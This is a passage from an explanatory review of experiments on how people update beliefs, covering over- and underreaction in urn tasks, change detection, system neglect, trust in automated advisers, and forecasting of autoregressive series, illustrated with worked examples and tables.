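Augenblick and colleagues explain the pattern by supposing that people know which way a signal points but are unsure how strong it is, so they adjust their estimate of its strength towards some typical value, which is too high for weak signals and too low for strong ones. If this is right, people with less precise estimates should make larger errors in both directions. The errors were larger among people whose responses varied more from problem to problem, and in the early rounds than in the later ones. In a March 2023 version of the paper, Augenblick and colleagues also report that people who got all three questions right on a test of careful reasoning gave weak signals 0.52 less weight than those who got none right.

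### Uncertainty about one's own reasoning

In a 2023 paper, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber studied a related idea, cognitive uncertainty, which is a person's doubt about whether their answer is the best one given the information they have. Someone can know the contents of both bags exactly and still doubt their calculation. In Enke and Graeber's model, people who are unsure stay closer to their prior, so they underreact on average.

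Augenblick and colleagues adapted Enke and Graeber's measure for their second experiment, asking people three times how certain they were that the best answer was within one percentage point of their own. People who were less certain responded less to differences in signal strength. The estimated effect was −0.54 with a standard error of 0.29, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

The two models predict different responses to weak signals. If people stay close to the prior, they always underreact, but if they judge a signal's strength to be closer to typical than it is, they overreact when the signal is weak. Augenblick and colleagues' results favour their own model when people can easily see which way the evidence points. Enke and Graeber's experiments did not include weak signals.

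### More than two possible states

The urn task usually has only two possible states. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, recruited 3,856 people online and gave them problems with 2, 3, 4, 5 or 11 bags. Each bag held 100 red and blue balls in a different known proportion. The computer picked a bag and showed the participant one ball drawn from it. The participant then estimated the probability that each bag was the one picked.

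To compare problems with different numbers of bags, Ba and colleagues calculate the share of red balls that a person's answers imply on average. Suppose there are two equally likely bags, with 30% and 70% red balls. The expected share is 50% before the draw, and a red ball should raise it to 58%. With five equally likely bags at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, a red ball should raise it only to 54%, because the ball may well have come from a middle bag. A person whose answers imply 56% in both problems underreacts in the first and overreacts in the second.

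When the bags were equally likely, people underreacted on average with two bags and overreacted with three or more. Adding middle bags to a two-bag problem increased overreaction, which was greatest with 11 bags. Overreaction was also greater when the balls were weaker evidence. With five bags, changing the most extreme bags from 90% to 60% of one colour raised average overreaction by 0.56 times the correct movement.

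People's reactions do not seem to be fully explained by their treating the extra bags as making the signal weaker. With three bags of 10%, 50% and 90% red, a red ball should raise the expected share of red by 21 percentage points, compared with only eight for two bags of 30% and 70%. People overreacted with the three bags and underreacted with the two, so the number of bags appears to have an effect of its own.

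Ba and colleagues suggest that people focus on the bag that best matches the ball. After a red ball, they think mainly about the bag with the most red balls and neglect the ones in the middle. A second process then pulls all the probabilities towards equality, because people are unsure how to work them out. The second process dominates when there are two bags, and the first when there are more. Ba and colleagues found that people overwhelmingly attended to the best-matching bag. Making attention scarcer increased overreaction. In a five-bag task designed to send attention to an effectively random bag, people underreacted on average.

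A large number of bags is not enough to cause overreaction. According to Ba and colleagues, Phillips and Edwards found underreaction in a task with ten bags, but those bags had only two different compositions, so people could treat the task as a problem with two states.

The two research groups disagree about how strongly people react to very weak signals. Ba and colleagues also ran a two-bag problem in which the ball pointed to the right bag 51% of the time. People moved only about 8% too far, whereas Augenblick and colleagues' curve implies that they would move almost twice as far as they should. The payment method does not explain this difference. Ba and colleagues avoided the binarized scoring rule, a common way of paying for accurate probabilities, citing evidence that it makes people's answers more conservative. They instead paid $10 if a randomly chosen answer was within three percentage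 points of the correct one. Augenblick and colleagues used a version of the binarized rule and still found the stronger overreaction.

### Averaging

A log-odds rule with full weight on the prior always moves a belief in the direction of the evidence, even if the step is too small, but averaging can move it the other way. James Shanteau proposed in the 1970s that people in urn tasks average the values of the samples they have seen, together with a neutral starting impression. If someone is 90% confident and then sees a sample that would justify 70% confidence by itself, any average of the two is below 90%. Under Bayes' rule, confidence should rise, because the new sample favours the state the person already thinks is likely.

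Shanteau first tested this with samples that favoured neither state. Such samples have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they should leave a belief unchanged, but people's beliefs moved back towards 0.5. This counts against Bayes' rule but not against every log-odds rule, because a rule that gives the prior a weight below 1 also moves a belief towards 0.5 after a neutral sample.

Lopes used clearly informative samples. In one experiment, 39 students judged whether a machine was producing mostly oversized or mostly undersized parts, with the more common fault affecting 75% of parts in either case. The students saw a sample of ten parts, moved an arrow along a scale to show their belief, then saw a second sample from the same machine and moved the arrow again.

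When both samples favoured the same fault, the students revised their judgments in the right direction 92% of the time if the stronger sample came second, but only 25% of the time if the weaker one did. A second experiment, in which 41 students judged whether a machine was working normally, gave similar results.

A log-odds rule would need unusual weights to produce this. In the first experiment, the average rating after the first sample was 0.91 when nine of its ten parts were oversized and 0.67 when six were. To lower a belief of 0.91 after the weaker sample, the rule would need a weight below 0.69 on the prior, but the pooled estimates of that weight are 0.90 and 0.95.

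The linear rule fits these ratings well if the "observation" for each sample is the rating it received when it came first. For example, students who saw one oversized part in ten and then eight in ten gave a final rating of 0.59, while those who saw the same samples in the opposite order gave 0.28. The correct probability of the "mostly oversized" state is 0.10 in both cases. With the average first ratings of 0.08 and 0.82, a learning rate of 0.7 gives 0.60 for the first order and 0.30 for the second. Lopes reports 16 pairs of samples that favoured opposite faults. The learning rate needed to match the average final rating is between 0.64 and 0.79 for every pair in both orders.

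Lopes thought that people compare the new sample with their current rating and move the rating part of the way towards the sample, without deliberately calculating an average. In her account, once they have turned the first sample into a rating, they no longer compare the samples directly, so they fail to notice that a sample of one in ten is more extreme than a sample of eight in ten.

The students may also have been estimating the proportion of oversized parts in the machine's output, rather than judging which of two states was true. Their first ratings were close to the proportion in the sample. Averaging two samples of equal size is a sensible way to estimate a proportion, but not to judge which state is true. Even when estimating a proportion, the students would have had no reason to give the second sample more weight than the first.

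Lopes describes a study by Eils, Seaver and Edwards that suggests people find it easier to average evidence than to add it up. One group of participants rated the total certainty that a set of samples justified, and another rated the average certainty per sample. When the researchers converted the ratings to log odds for the whole set, the ratings of average certainty were more accurate, though slightly too extreme.

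Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, published in 1992, allows for both averaging and adding:

new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the evidence − reference point)

If people compare new evidence with their old belief, they follow the linear rule, and mildly favourable evidence can lower a strong belief. If they compare it with a fixed neutral value, favourable evidence always raises the belief. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to average when they estimate a position on a scale, and to add when they judge whether evidence supports or contradicts a hypothesis. Lopes's rating scale had one fault at each end, which may have encouraged averaging.

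Ba and colleagues' more recent data contain a similar pattern. In some of their two-bag problems, one bag had a prior probability of 0.7. The table compares Bayes' rule with a log-odds rule that uses the pooled weights of 0.47 and 0.90, and with a simple average of the prior and the answer the ball alone would justify. The last column gives the direction of people's average error.

| Ball | Bayes' rule | Log-odds rule | Simple average | People's average response |
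|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the likelier bag, 60% accurate | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.65 | Wrong direction |
| Favours the likelier bag, 90% accurate | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.80 | Too small |
| Favours the other bag, 60% accurate | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.55 | Too large |
| Favours the other bag, 90% accurate | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Too small |

The simple average gives the correct direction for all four errors, and the log-odds rule does so for two. After a ball that favoured the likelier bag, people moved their estimates in the wrong direction nearly 30% of the time, almost three times as often as after other balls.

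Ba and colleagues explain these errors without averaging. In their model, uncertainty pulls people's answers towards equal probabilities for all bags, which can also lower a belief after weak favourable evidence. Augenblick and colleagues' second experiment fits this model better than averaging. The green deck had a low prior only because there were more decks, all equally likely, so a pull towards equal probabilities would move people towards the correct prior. People did give the prior almost full weight, whereas averaging would have made them neglect it. The best evidence for averaging therefore comes from tasks like Lopes's, where people see several samples in turn.

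### Random error

Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that random error could make accurate people look biased. Suppose the correct answer is 0.97. Two thirds of people give it, and the rest pick a number between 0 and 1 at random. The average answer is 0.81, because errors near the top of the scale have much more room to go down than up. This looks like underreaction, although most people were exactly right.

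The same errors can look like overconfidence if the researcher groups the data differently. Some people answer 0.97 by accident when the correct answer is much lower, so across all answers of 0.97, the event happens less than 97% of the time. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed that the same judgments can therefore appear too cautious when grouped by the correct answer and too extreme when grouped by people's answers.

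Random error might explain part of the pooled result. Errors that average zero in log odds do not change the expected weight on the evidence when the prior is known exactly. But some experiments use people's previous answers as the prior, and if those answers are noisy measures of what people believed, the regression underestimates the prior's influence. Noise might therefore produce an estimated prior weight of 0.90 or 0.95 even if people use their priors correctly.

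Completely random answers reduce the weight on the evidence. If a share of answers is random and the rest are correct, the average log odds shrink by that share. Weights of 0.47 and 0.33 would therefore require 53% and 67% of answers to be random. About half of the random answers would favor the wrong urn, which is at least a quarter of all answers. In Ba and colleagues' two-bag problems with equal priors, only about one answer in ten moved in the wrong direction. If random answering caused all of these errors, at most about 20% of answers would be random, and the weight would be about 0.8.

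People also make few random errors when the problem is easy. Augenblick and colleagues included 72 trials in which both decks had the same composition, so the card carried no information. In 96% of them, people answered exactly 50%. People had no trouble reporting a probability they knew, so any error must come mainly from the difficulty of interpreting evidence.

Random error around the correct answer also cannot explain the overreaction with three or more bags, because random answers pull the average back towards equal probabilities. Such error could produce overreaction to weak signals if people knew the right direction and never crossed 0.5, because errors that would have taken them below 0.5 would instead leave them at 0.5 or above, which raises the average. But the error would then not be purely random, because it would depend on what people understand about the evidence.

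Lopes's results are harder still to attribute to random error. If the students had moved the arrow up or down at random, they would have moved it in the right direction about half the time. They moved it in the right direction in only 25% of cases when the weaker sample came second, and in 92% when the stronger one did.

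## Experiments in which the unknown state changes

When the hidden state can change, people raise their learning rates after surprising outcomes and lower them in calm periods, as Bayes' rule requires, but they usually adjust too little. They therefore tend to overreact in stable, noisy settings and underreact in unstable settings with clear signals.

### A number whose mean jumps

In 2010, Matthew Nassar, Robert Wilson, Benjamin Heasly and Joshua Gold published an experiment that measured a person's learning rate on every trial. Nassar's 2012 thesis, *A Computational Role for Arousal in Optimal Inference*, also includes the full account as a chapter. Participants saw a series of numbers between 0 and 300 and predicted the next one each time. The computer drew the numbers from a normal distribution and occasionally changed its mean without warning. Each mean lasted at least five trials, and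 the mean changed on 4% of trials on average. The distribution's standard deviation was 5, 15, 25 or 35 and stayed the same for 200 trials.

After each number, participants could keep their prediction, move it part of the way to the new number, or move it all the way. Dividing the move by the prediction error gives the learning rate for that trial, so the researchers did not have to infer it from a model. Participants earned between $8 and $15, depending on their accuracy.

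An exact Bayesian would need a growing list of hypotheses about when the mean last changed. Nassar and his co-authors replaced the list with a single number, the expected run length r, which is roughly how many of the latest observations came from the current mean. The forecaster then uses the linear rule with a rate that changes from trial to trial:

learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

Ω is the probability that the mean has just changed, judged after seeing the latest number. τ, the relative uncertainty, is the share of the expected squared error that comes from not knowing the mean exactly, assuming it has not changed. In this task τ equals 1/(r + 1). If a change is certain, the rate is 1, because earlier numbers are irrelevant. If a change is impossible, the rate is τ, which falls as observations accumulate, as it would for a fixed mean.

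Ω comes from Bayes' rule. After a change, the next number could be anywhere from 0 to 300 with equal probability. Without a change, it should be close to the prediction. If H is the probability of a change on any trial, then

Ω = (H/300) / (H/300 + (1 − H) × f)

where f is the height of the normal curve at the observed error. Jepma, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, use the same two quantities to analyse a version of the task in which the numbers are the landing places of missiles.

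Suppose that H is 0.1, the errors have a standard deviation of 20 when the mean has not changed, and τ is 0.1. For an error of 10, f is 0.0176 and Ω is 0.02. For an error of 60, f is 0.00022 and Ω is 0.63. The table shows the resulting learning rates.

| Prediction error | Probability of a change, Ω | Learning rate | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 3 |
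| 40 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 8 |
| 60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 40 |
| 80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 79 |

The rate hardly changes for errors of up to 20, then rises steeply once an error is too large for noise to explain well. As with the share price that jumped from $10 to $20, no fixed rate can both filter out noise and adjust quickly to a real change.

A surprise also affects the trials that follow. A τ of 0.1 corresponds to a run length of 9. After the error of 60, the expected run length falls to 4.4 and τ rises to 0.19. After an error of 80, τ rises to 0.46, so the next number gets almost half the weight even if it is close to the new prediction.

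Nassar and colleagues found that this rule was nearly as accurate as the full Bayesian method, and that both were more accurate than the best fixed learning rate. The advantage depends on abrupt changes. Jepma and colleagues point out that raising the learning rate after a large error is a mistake if the setting is noisy but never changes.

### How far people adapt

The participants' learning rates covered the whole range from 0 to 1. They were higher just after the mean changed, then declined over many trials, more slowly than the prediction errors did. The same error produced a larger response when the numbers were less noisy, as it should. Shuffling each person's learning rates into a random order raised the average error by about 2.6 points, so people were using high rates at the right times.

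But the adjustment was too small. The rank correlation between learning rates and the size of the error, measured in standard deviations of the noise, was only 0.15. People also differed a great deal. One person's average learning rate was 0.07 and another's was 0.71. Those with high rates did relatively well just after a change and badly in stable periods, while those with low rates did the opposite.

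When Nassar and his co-authors fitted the near-Bayesian rule to each person by varying H, most people behaved as if changes were much more frequent than they were. In one version of the task, participants also marked a range that they were 85% sure would contain the next number. Those with high learning rates marked narrower ranges, even though more confidence would seem to call for smaller adjustments. Overestimating how often changes happen could explain this, because someone who attributes most errors to changes will see little noise in the numbers and expect the next one to be close to their prediction.

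Even with a separate value of H for each person, the rule adapted more than people did. One of two changes the researchers tried was to assume that people give too little weight to the size of the error when they judge whether the mean has changed. In the example above, halving this weight on the log scale gives a learning rate of 0.14 after an error of 10 and 0.37 after an error of 60, so the forecaster overreacts slightly to the small error and underreacts badly to the large one. This version described 29 of the 30 participants better than a fixed learning rate did.

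The other revised model assumes that people use the evidence properly but wrongly believe that the mean also drifts a little on every trial. This model fit better than a fixed learning rate for 28 of the 30 participants. The two revised models produce similar behaviour, so predictions alone cannot show whether people use a poor rule or have a wrong belief about how the mean changes.

A model with a fixed learning rate hides this variation, and its estimate can be misleading. Suppose a person follows the near-Bayesian rule exactly, with the learning rates in the table, and makes nine errors of 10 and one of 60. Fitting a single learning rate by least squares gives 0.55, because the large error has the most weight in the fit. The person never used a rate close to 0.55, and the fitted model predicts a move of 5.5 after each small error, when the person moved by about 1.2.

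*Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* (Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues, 2017) provides evidence that people can understand a task better than their predictions suggest. The study compared 24 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 25 other people. Participants placed a bucket on a ring to catch particles flying out from the centre, and said how confident they were before each particle appeared. The average direction of the particles had a 12.5% chance of changing on each trial.

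The patients had an average learning rate of 0.52, compared with 0.31 for the others. In both groups the rate rose with the size of the error, but the patients' rates depended less on the probability of a change and more on the latest error. Their confidence still fell after changes and recovered in the same way as the others'. The patients seem to have understood the task fairly well but not used that understanding when they moved the bucket. The result may not apply to other people, whose confidence and predictions were more closely linked.

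### Two linear rules instead of one

Wilson and colleagues proposed a mixture of linear rules that would let people adapt without calculating the probability of a change. The forecast is the weighted average of the rules' predictions. After each observation, the forecaster multiplies each rule's weight by the likelihood of that observation under the rule, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The forecaster also shifts some weight to the fastest rule, in case the state has just changed, and some towards the slower rules, in case it has not.

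A surprising outcome raises the overall learning rate because fast rules normally make larger errors. If the mean is stable and the noise has variance σ², a rule with learning rate α has a predictive variance of about σ²(1 + α) in this model. If two rules have learning rates of 0.9 and 0.4, equal weights and the same current prediction, and σ is 10, an error of 60 is about 25 times as likely under the fast rule as under the slow one. The fast rule's weight then rises to 0.96, and the combined learning rate is 0.88. If the error is 10 instead, it is slightly more likely under the slow rule, and the combined rate is 0.64.

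Wilson and colleagues originally reported that a mixture of three rules fitted people's predictions best. In *Correction*, Wilson, Nassar and colleagues (2018) fixed a mistake in how their program shifted weight between the rules, and a mixture of two rules then fitted best. The two rules had average learning rates of 0.92 and 0.43. In the corrected simulations, adding a second rule still improved accuracy much more than adding a third.

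With a single linear rule, the average fitted rate was 0.88, which would mean that people almost copy the last number. In the mixture, the slower rule moves the prediction less than half as far. Part of the difference may arise because large errors influence a fixed-rate fit, as in the example above. The fitted mixture also implies that people expected a change on 36% of trials, and the full Bayesian model implies 50%. If people believed that changes were so frequent, their high learning rates would make sense, but fitting a model can also produce a high H because the model has no other way to reproduce strong reactions to noise.

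### System neglect

In the number task, people have to work out how noisy the series is and how often it changes. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) reports that people still adapted too little when they were given this information. Participants saw balls drawn from a bin that was mostly red. Before each draw, the computer might switch permanently to a mostly blue bin. The probability of a switch was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20%, and the more common colour made up 60%, 75% or 90% of each bin. Both figures stayed on the screen throughout each series of ten draws.

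Massey and Wu predicted that people would pay attention mainly to the balls and not enough to the "system" that produced them, meaning the switching probability and the composition of the bins. They called this system neglect. Someone who reacts similarly to a blue ball in every system will react too little where switches are common and the bins are very different, and too much where switches are rare and the bins are similar. The prediction is about how reactions differ between settings, so it would still hold if people underreacted everywhere, provided they underreacted least in the stable, noisy settings.

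In the first study, 40 students gave the probability that the bin had already switched. Massey and Wu compared each revision with the one that Bayes' rule required from the person's own previous answer. After a blue ball in the most unstable and precise setting, the typical required revision was 23 percentage points, and people moved by 12. In the most stable and noisy setting, the required revision was 6 points, and people moved by 2. As predicted, people fell short by more percentage points in the unstable setting. But they made about half the required revision there and only 39% in the stable setting, so this comparison is weak evidence by itself.

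The fitted model gives a clearer picture because it separates the effect of the switching probability from that of the likelihood ratio of each ball. It multiplies the switching probability by one weight and raises the likelihood ratio to the power of a second weight, and both weights can differ between settings. The fitted weights imply that people treated a switching probability of 2% as about 3.4% and one of 20% as about 10%, so a tenfold difference had the effect of a threefold one. They also imply that people treated a likelihood ratio of 1.5 as about 2.1 and one of 9 as about 5.5. This resembles the overreaction to weak signals and underreaction to strong ones that Augenblick and colleagues found for a fixed state.

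As with a fixed state, random error could produce some of this pattern. To test this, Massey and Wu ran a second study with 32 students, using sequences that had almost the same Bayesian answer in different systems. For example, the probability that the bin had switched was 41% both after three red balls followed by three blue ones in a stable, noisy system and after red, red, blue, red, blue, red in an unstable, precise one. Errors that depend only on the correct answer should be the same in both cases. The students instead gave higher answers in stable, noisy systems and lower answers in unstable, precise ones, and 29 of the 32 showed the predicted pattern in most comparisons.

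In a third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball. They were right 64% of the time, while a Bayesian would have been right 69% of the time. Their gain over guessing was therefore about three quarters of the Bayesian's, much less than the 99% that Klumpp calculated for a well-tuned linear rule in a related task. They changed their predictions 42% more often than the Bayesian, whereas people in the first study had mostly underreacted, so the form of the answer seems to affect how strongly people react overall. Massey and Wu suggest that a probability scale allows people to make small adjustments from their last answer, whereas a prediction of red or blue forces them to switch completely or not at all.

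The third study also shows how much evidence people needed before predicting blue for the first time. On average, the Bayesian probability of the blue bin was only 0.11 when they did so in the most stable, noisy setting, and 0.90 in the most unstable, precise setting. A Bayesian would switch as soon as the probability passed 0.5. However, the 0.90 figure exaggerates people's delay, because a single blue ball in that setting usually lifts the Bayesian probability for the next draw from about 0.2 to between 0.75 and 0.78. Even a Bayesian would therefore first predict blue at a probability well above 0.5.

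Practice sometimes improves performance. In the first study, system neglect was strongest in the first quarter of the session and changed little after that. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2013) kept each participant in one of 12 systems for 20 series of ten draws. Average performance improved, but system neglect did not disappear. People improved significantly in some systems and hardly at all in others, depending partly on how consistent the feedback was.

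*Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* fits the system-neglect model to the probability estimates of 30 people and reproduces their individual over- and underreactions. *Decision Making Under Impending Regime Shifts* extends the model to pricing decisions, where people's attitudes to risk also affect how they respond.

### How one habit produces both errors

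*Demand Forecasting Behavior* (Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen, 2011) reports the same pattern in people's forecasts of product demand. Participants overreacted to forecast errors in relatively stable series and underreacted in relatively unstable ones. These biases reduced accuracy more in the stable series.

Learning rates that vary too little between settings are enough to explain all of this. When a mean drifts in random steps, the best fixed learning rate is 0.10 if the variance of the steps is 1% of the noise variance, and 0.62 if the two variances are equal. A forecaster who notices the difference between the series but raises the rate only from 0.3 to 0.5 would update too much in the first series and too little in the second.

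| Series | Best rate | Rate used | Error | Excess mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.10 | 0.30 | Overreaction | 8% |
| Unstable | 0.62 | 0.50 | Underreaction | 2% |

A single bias can explain the forecaster's errors in both stable and unstable series, but it need not cause a larger loss in the stable series. With learning rates of 0.15 and 0.3, the excess would be 1% in the stable series and 20% in the unstable one. If people's forecasts in the demand experiment were close to the linear rule, the larger loss in the stable series therefore suggests that their learning rates tended to be too high as well as too similar.

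When a single experiment finds underreaction, the participants may therefore have reacted about as strongly as they usually do, but in a setting that called for a stronger reaction.

### Updating every time or holding and jumping

The linear rule changes the forecast after every observation, unless the prediction was exactly right. In 2014, Randy Gallistel and colleagues published an experiment in which people did not seem to update this way. Participants watched a long series of coloured rings drawn from a box and used a slider to show their estimate of the share of one colour. The true share occasionally changed. Participants often left the slider alone for many draws and then moved it, sometimes a long way and sometimes only slightly. They could also report that they thought the box had changed, and they sometimes withdrew the report later.

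Gallistel and colleagues argued that no rule that updates on every trial could explain these patterns. In their model, people keep an estimate until recent draws give them enough reason to think it is wrong. Strickland and colleagues call this the "if it ain't broke" model. Once people reject an estimate, they decide whether the box has changed, their estimate was poor all along, or they were wrong to report an earlier change.

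Mel Win Khaw, Luminita Stevens and Michael Woodford studied a similar task in 2017 and also found that people moved in jumps. Many of these moves were small, which is evidence against a simple economic explanation they considered, in which moving the slider has a fixed cost. People would then wait until the benefit exceeded the cost, and should never make small moves. Participants also responded differently to the same information, and preferred round numbers even when these took more effort to select. Khaw, Stevens and Woodford prefer a model in which attention is costly. In this model, people are more likely to adjust when they have more to gain, but both the timing and the new estimate are partly random.

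A slider that stays still is poor evidence that the person's belief has not changed. Suppose someone's private estimate follows the linear rule with a learning rate of 0.02, and they move the slider only when it is at least five percentage points away from that estimate. The estimate and the slider both start at 50%, and the person then sees six successes in a row. The estimate rises after each success but reaches only 54.8% after the fifth, so the slider stays at 50%. After the sixth, the estimate reaches 55.7% and the person moves the slider to match. A constant threshold like this rules out slider movements of less than five points, but a threshold that varies from trial to trial allows them.

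Mattias Forsgren, Peter Juslin and Ronald van den Berg defended trial-by-trial updating in 2023. They argued that Gallistel and colleagues had given people two tasks, estimating a probability and deciding whether it had changed. In Forsgren and colleagues' model, people estimate the probability with the linear rule and detect a change by accumulating evidence of it until the evidence reaches a limit. The model reproduced the main patterns in the data and fitted better than the model of Gallistel and colleagues.

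According to Strickland and colleagues, Forsgren's work also suggests that the jumps may come partly from the design of the experiments, because people had to make an effort to change an estimate but not to keep it. It also found that two linear rules fitted better than one. In the two-rule model, people use a slow rule and switch to a fast one after a large enough error. This is close to the two-rule mixture that best fitted predictions in the number task.

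Both sides agree that reported estimates stay still and then jump. The underlying beliefs may do the same, or they may change on every trial, and slider responses alone cannot show which. Making it equally easy to keep and to change an answer would remove one reason people leave the slider in place when their beliefs have changed, but people who round their answers would still appear to hold their estimates constant.

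### Noise inside the calculation

Models of learning usually add randomness at the last step, when a person turns a belief into a response. Charles Findling and colleagues argued in 2019 that much of the randomness arises earlier, while people update the belief. In their experiments, people chose repeatedly between options whose rewards changed over time. They sometimes chose the option that seemed worse based on past rewards, which researchers often interpret as deliberate exploration. Findling and colleagues attributed more than half of these choices to randomness in updating.

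The two kinds of noise affect later answers differently. A slip of the hand on the slider affects only one answer, but an error in updating becomes part of the belief. Under the linear rule with a learning rate of 0.3, 70% of that error remains after the next observation and 49% after the one after that. Errors in successive answers will then be similar, and a researcher who assumes that all noise occurs at the response may mistake this similarity for a stable bias.

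Noise of this kind can help people adapt. In a 2021 paper, Findling, Nicolas Chopin and Etienne Koechlin studied a model in which people do not estimate how often the environment changes. The noise in each update is proportional to how much the belief changes, much as people's errors in judging weights grow with the weight. Beliefs therefore stay fairly steady when outcomes are as expected and vary more after a surprise, which keeps the model from becoming too certain to respond to a change. In simulations its choices were close to optimal, and it described people's choices better than models that explicitly track the rate of change.

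In a 2021 study by Arthur Prat-Carrabin and colleagues, participants estimated a hidden position that sometimes jumped. In one condition a jump was equally likely at any time, and in the other jumps came at fairly regular intervals. When jumps were regular, participants reacted more strongly when one was due. How much their answers varied also depended on the timing of the jumps. Models that added noise only to the response did not explain this well. The best models assumed that people represent their uncertainty by a small set of possible positions, drawn at random and updated as evidence arrives.

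Noise and bias are therefore hard to separate in changing environments. Relying on a few random samples can make people's answers both variable and a poor approximation to Bayes' rule. But system neglect remains even after allowing for noise. In Massey and Wu's matched sequences, people's typical answers depended on the system even when the correct answer did not.

### Learning how reliable a machine is

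Judging an automated adviser's accuracy is another version of the same task, in which the adviser is either right or wrong each time. Strickland and colleagues reanalysed three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, keeping 240 of the 260 students. In some conditions the adviser's accuracy moved back and forth between 95% and 55%. In others it dropped from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 classifications and then recovered. Hutchinson and colleagues had found that people's judgments lagged behind these changes and did not fully catch up. The adviser's latest performance had a large effect on those judgments.

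This recency effect is a problem for a Bayesian model in which the adviser's accuracy never changes, because such a model gives every outcome the same weight. Suppose the adviser is right in 36 of its first 40 classifications and in 12 of the next 40. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior and assumes a fixed accuracy would estimate it at about 60%, twice the adviser's current accuracy of 30%. A linear forecaster with a learning rate of 0.1 who starts the second period at 90% would end it at about 31% on average. Wang and colleagues had earlier fitted the fixed-accuracy model to people's judgments. It worked reasonably well for some participants, but others changed their minds faster than the model allowed.

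A Bayesian who expected changes would also respond to recent outcomes, so a recency effect alone is not evidence for the linear rule. Strickland and colleagues therefore compared several explanations for each person, including one linear rule, a fast and a slow rule together, and the "if it ain't broke" model. They also considered the possibility that people base their judgments on remembered outcomes. Someone who averages many memories, with recent ones more likely to come to mind, will behave much like a linear forecaster, while someone who recalls only one or two will give far more erratic answers.

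*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* found underreaction instead. Its 240 participants used the same simulated AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. The system's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. After every trial, participants saw whether the AI had been right and estimated its future accuracy. Within a task, they revised their estimates about half as much as the Bayesian benchmark.

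They also carried beliefs from one task to the next. When their final estimate in one task was ten points higher, their starting estimate in the next was three to four points higher. The study treats a complete reset as rational, but this is debatable because a system that is good at grammar may well be better than average at planning trips. Someone who believes this should carry over part of the estimate.

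*The Belief Update Gate* reanalyzes the same data and shows that the average combines two very different kinds of response. Across all trials, people's revisions had a slope of 0.494 against the Bayesian ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. The reported belief did not change in 67.3% of trials, and in the rest the slope was 0.949.

The second figure leaves out all the occasions on which people should have changed their answer and did not, so it does not show that they are nearly Bayesian once they decide to update. People were more likely to change their answer when the outcome was further from what they expected, which brings the overall slope closer to one half. If they had been equally likely to change it whatever the outcome, the overall slope would have been roughly a third of 0.949, or about 0.31.

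Some of the unchanged answers may be due to rounding. Suppose someone's estimate is 70% and, in Bayesian terms, rests on the equivalent of 19 observations. A success should raise it to 71.5% and a failure should lower it to 66.5%. A perfect Bayesian who rounds to the nearest five would report 70 again after the success and 65 after the failure. They would seem to ignore the success and overreact to the failure, even though their underlying beliefs were correct.

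## Experiments in which people forecast a series of numbers

In many series, part of any unusual value carries over to the next one. For example, a company that sells more than usual this quarter will probably sell somewhat more than usual next quarter. People who forecast such series in experiments overreact to the latest value, and they overreact most when that value is least useful for predicting the next one. Their average overreaction raises the mean squared error by about 20% at most, and variation around that average raises it much more.

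### The autoregressive series and its best forecast

Most of these experiments use a first-order autoregressive series, in which

X(t+1) = μ + ρ × (X(t) − μ) + shock

Here μ is the long-run mean, and the persistence ρ is the share of the current deviation from μ that is expected to remain in the next period. The shocks are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². If ρ is 0, each value is an independent draw around μ. If ρ is 1, the series is a random walk, which has no tendency to return to a mean.

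Nobody can predict the shocks, so the best forecast leaves them out. For the value h periods ahead, it is

μ + ρ^h × (X(t) − μ)

Suppose the mean is 0, the persistence is 0.6 and the latest value is 40. The best forecast is 24 for the next value, 14.4 for the one after that, and 0.2 for the tenth value ahead.

The linear rule matches the best forecast only at the two extremes of persistence. In a random walk, the best forecast is the latest value, which is the linear rule with a learning rate of 1. With no persistence, a forecaster who knows the mean should always forecast it, which corresponds to a learning rate of 0. Between these extremes, the best forecast lies part of the way from the latest value back to a fixed mean, but the linear rule does not include a fixed mean. For a persistence of 0.6, the best constant learning rate is 0.67, and the mean squared error is 17% above the minimum.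 For a persistence of 0.8, the best rate is 0.875, and the error is 10% above the minimum.

### How people respond to the latest value

In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned people to series with a persistence of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Every series had a mean of 0 and shocks with a standard deviation of 20. The baseline experiment had 207 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw a chart of 40 past values and then made forecasts for 40 rounds. In each round they forecast the next two values and then saw the first of these appear on the chart. They earned more money for more accurate forecasts. The instructions described the series only as a "stable random process".

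The researchers measured how strongly people reacted to the latest value by regressing people's forecasts on it. The slope is the persistence the forecasts imply. If it is higher than the true persistence, people are overreacting. The table gives the results from the 2021 version of the paper. The appendix to the published version has the same figures for true persistence from 0.2 to 0.8.

| True persistence | Implied persistence | Rise in mean squared error from this bias |
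|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 16% |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.99 | Under 1% |

The last column is a separate calculation, not a result from the paper. A forecaster who uses the implied persistence instead of the true one misses the best forecast by the difference between them times X(t) − μ. The average square of X(t) − μ is σ²/(1 − ρ²), so the mean squared error rises, as a share of its minimum σ², by

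(implied − true)² / (1 − true²)

This formula does not apply to a random walk, because its variance keeps growing. Over 80 values starting from zero, however, an implied persistence of 0.99 raises forecast error by less than 1%. The calculation includes average overreaction but not individual noise.

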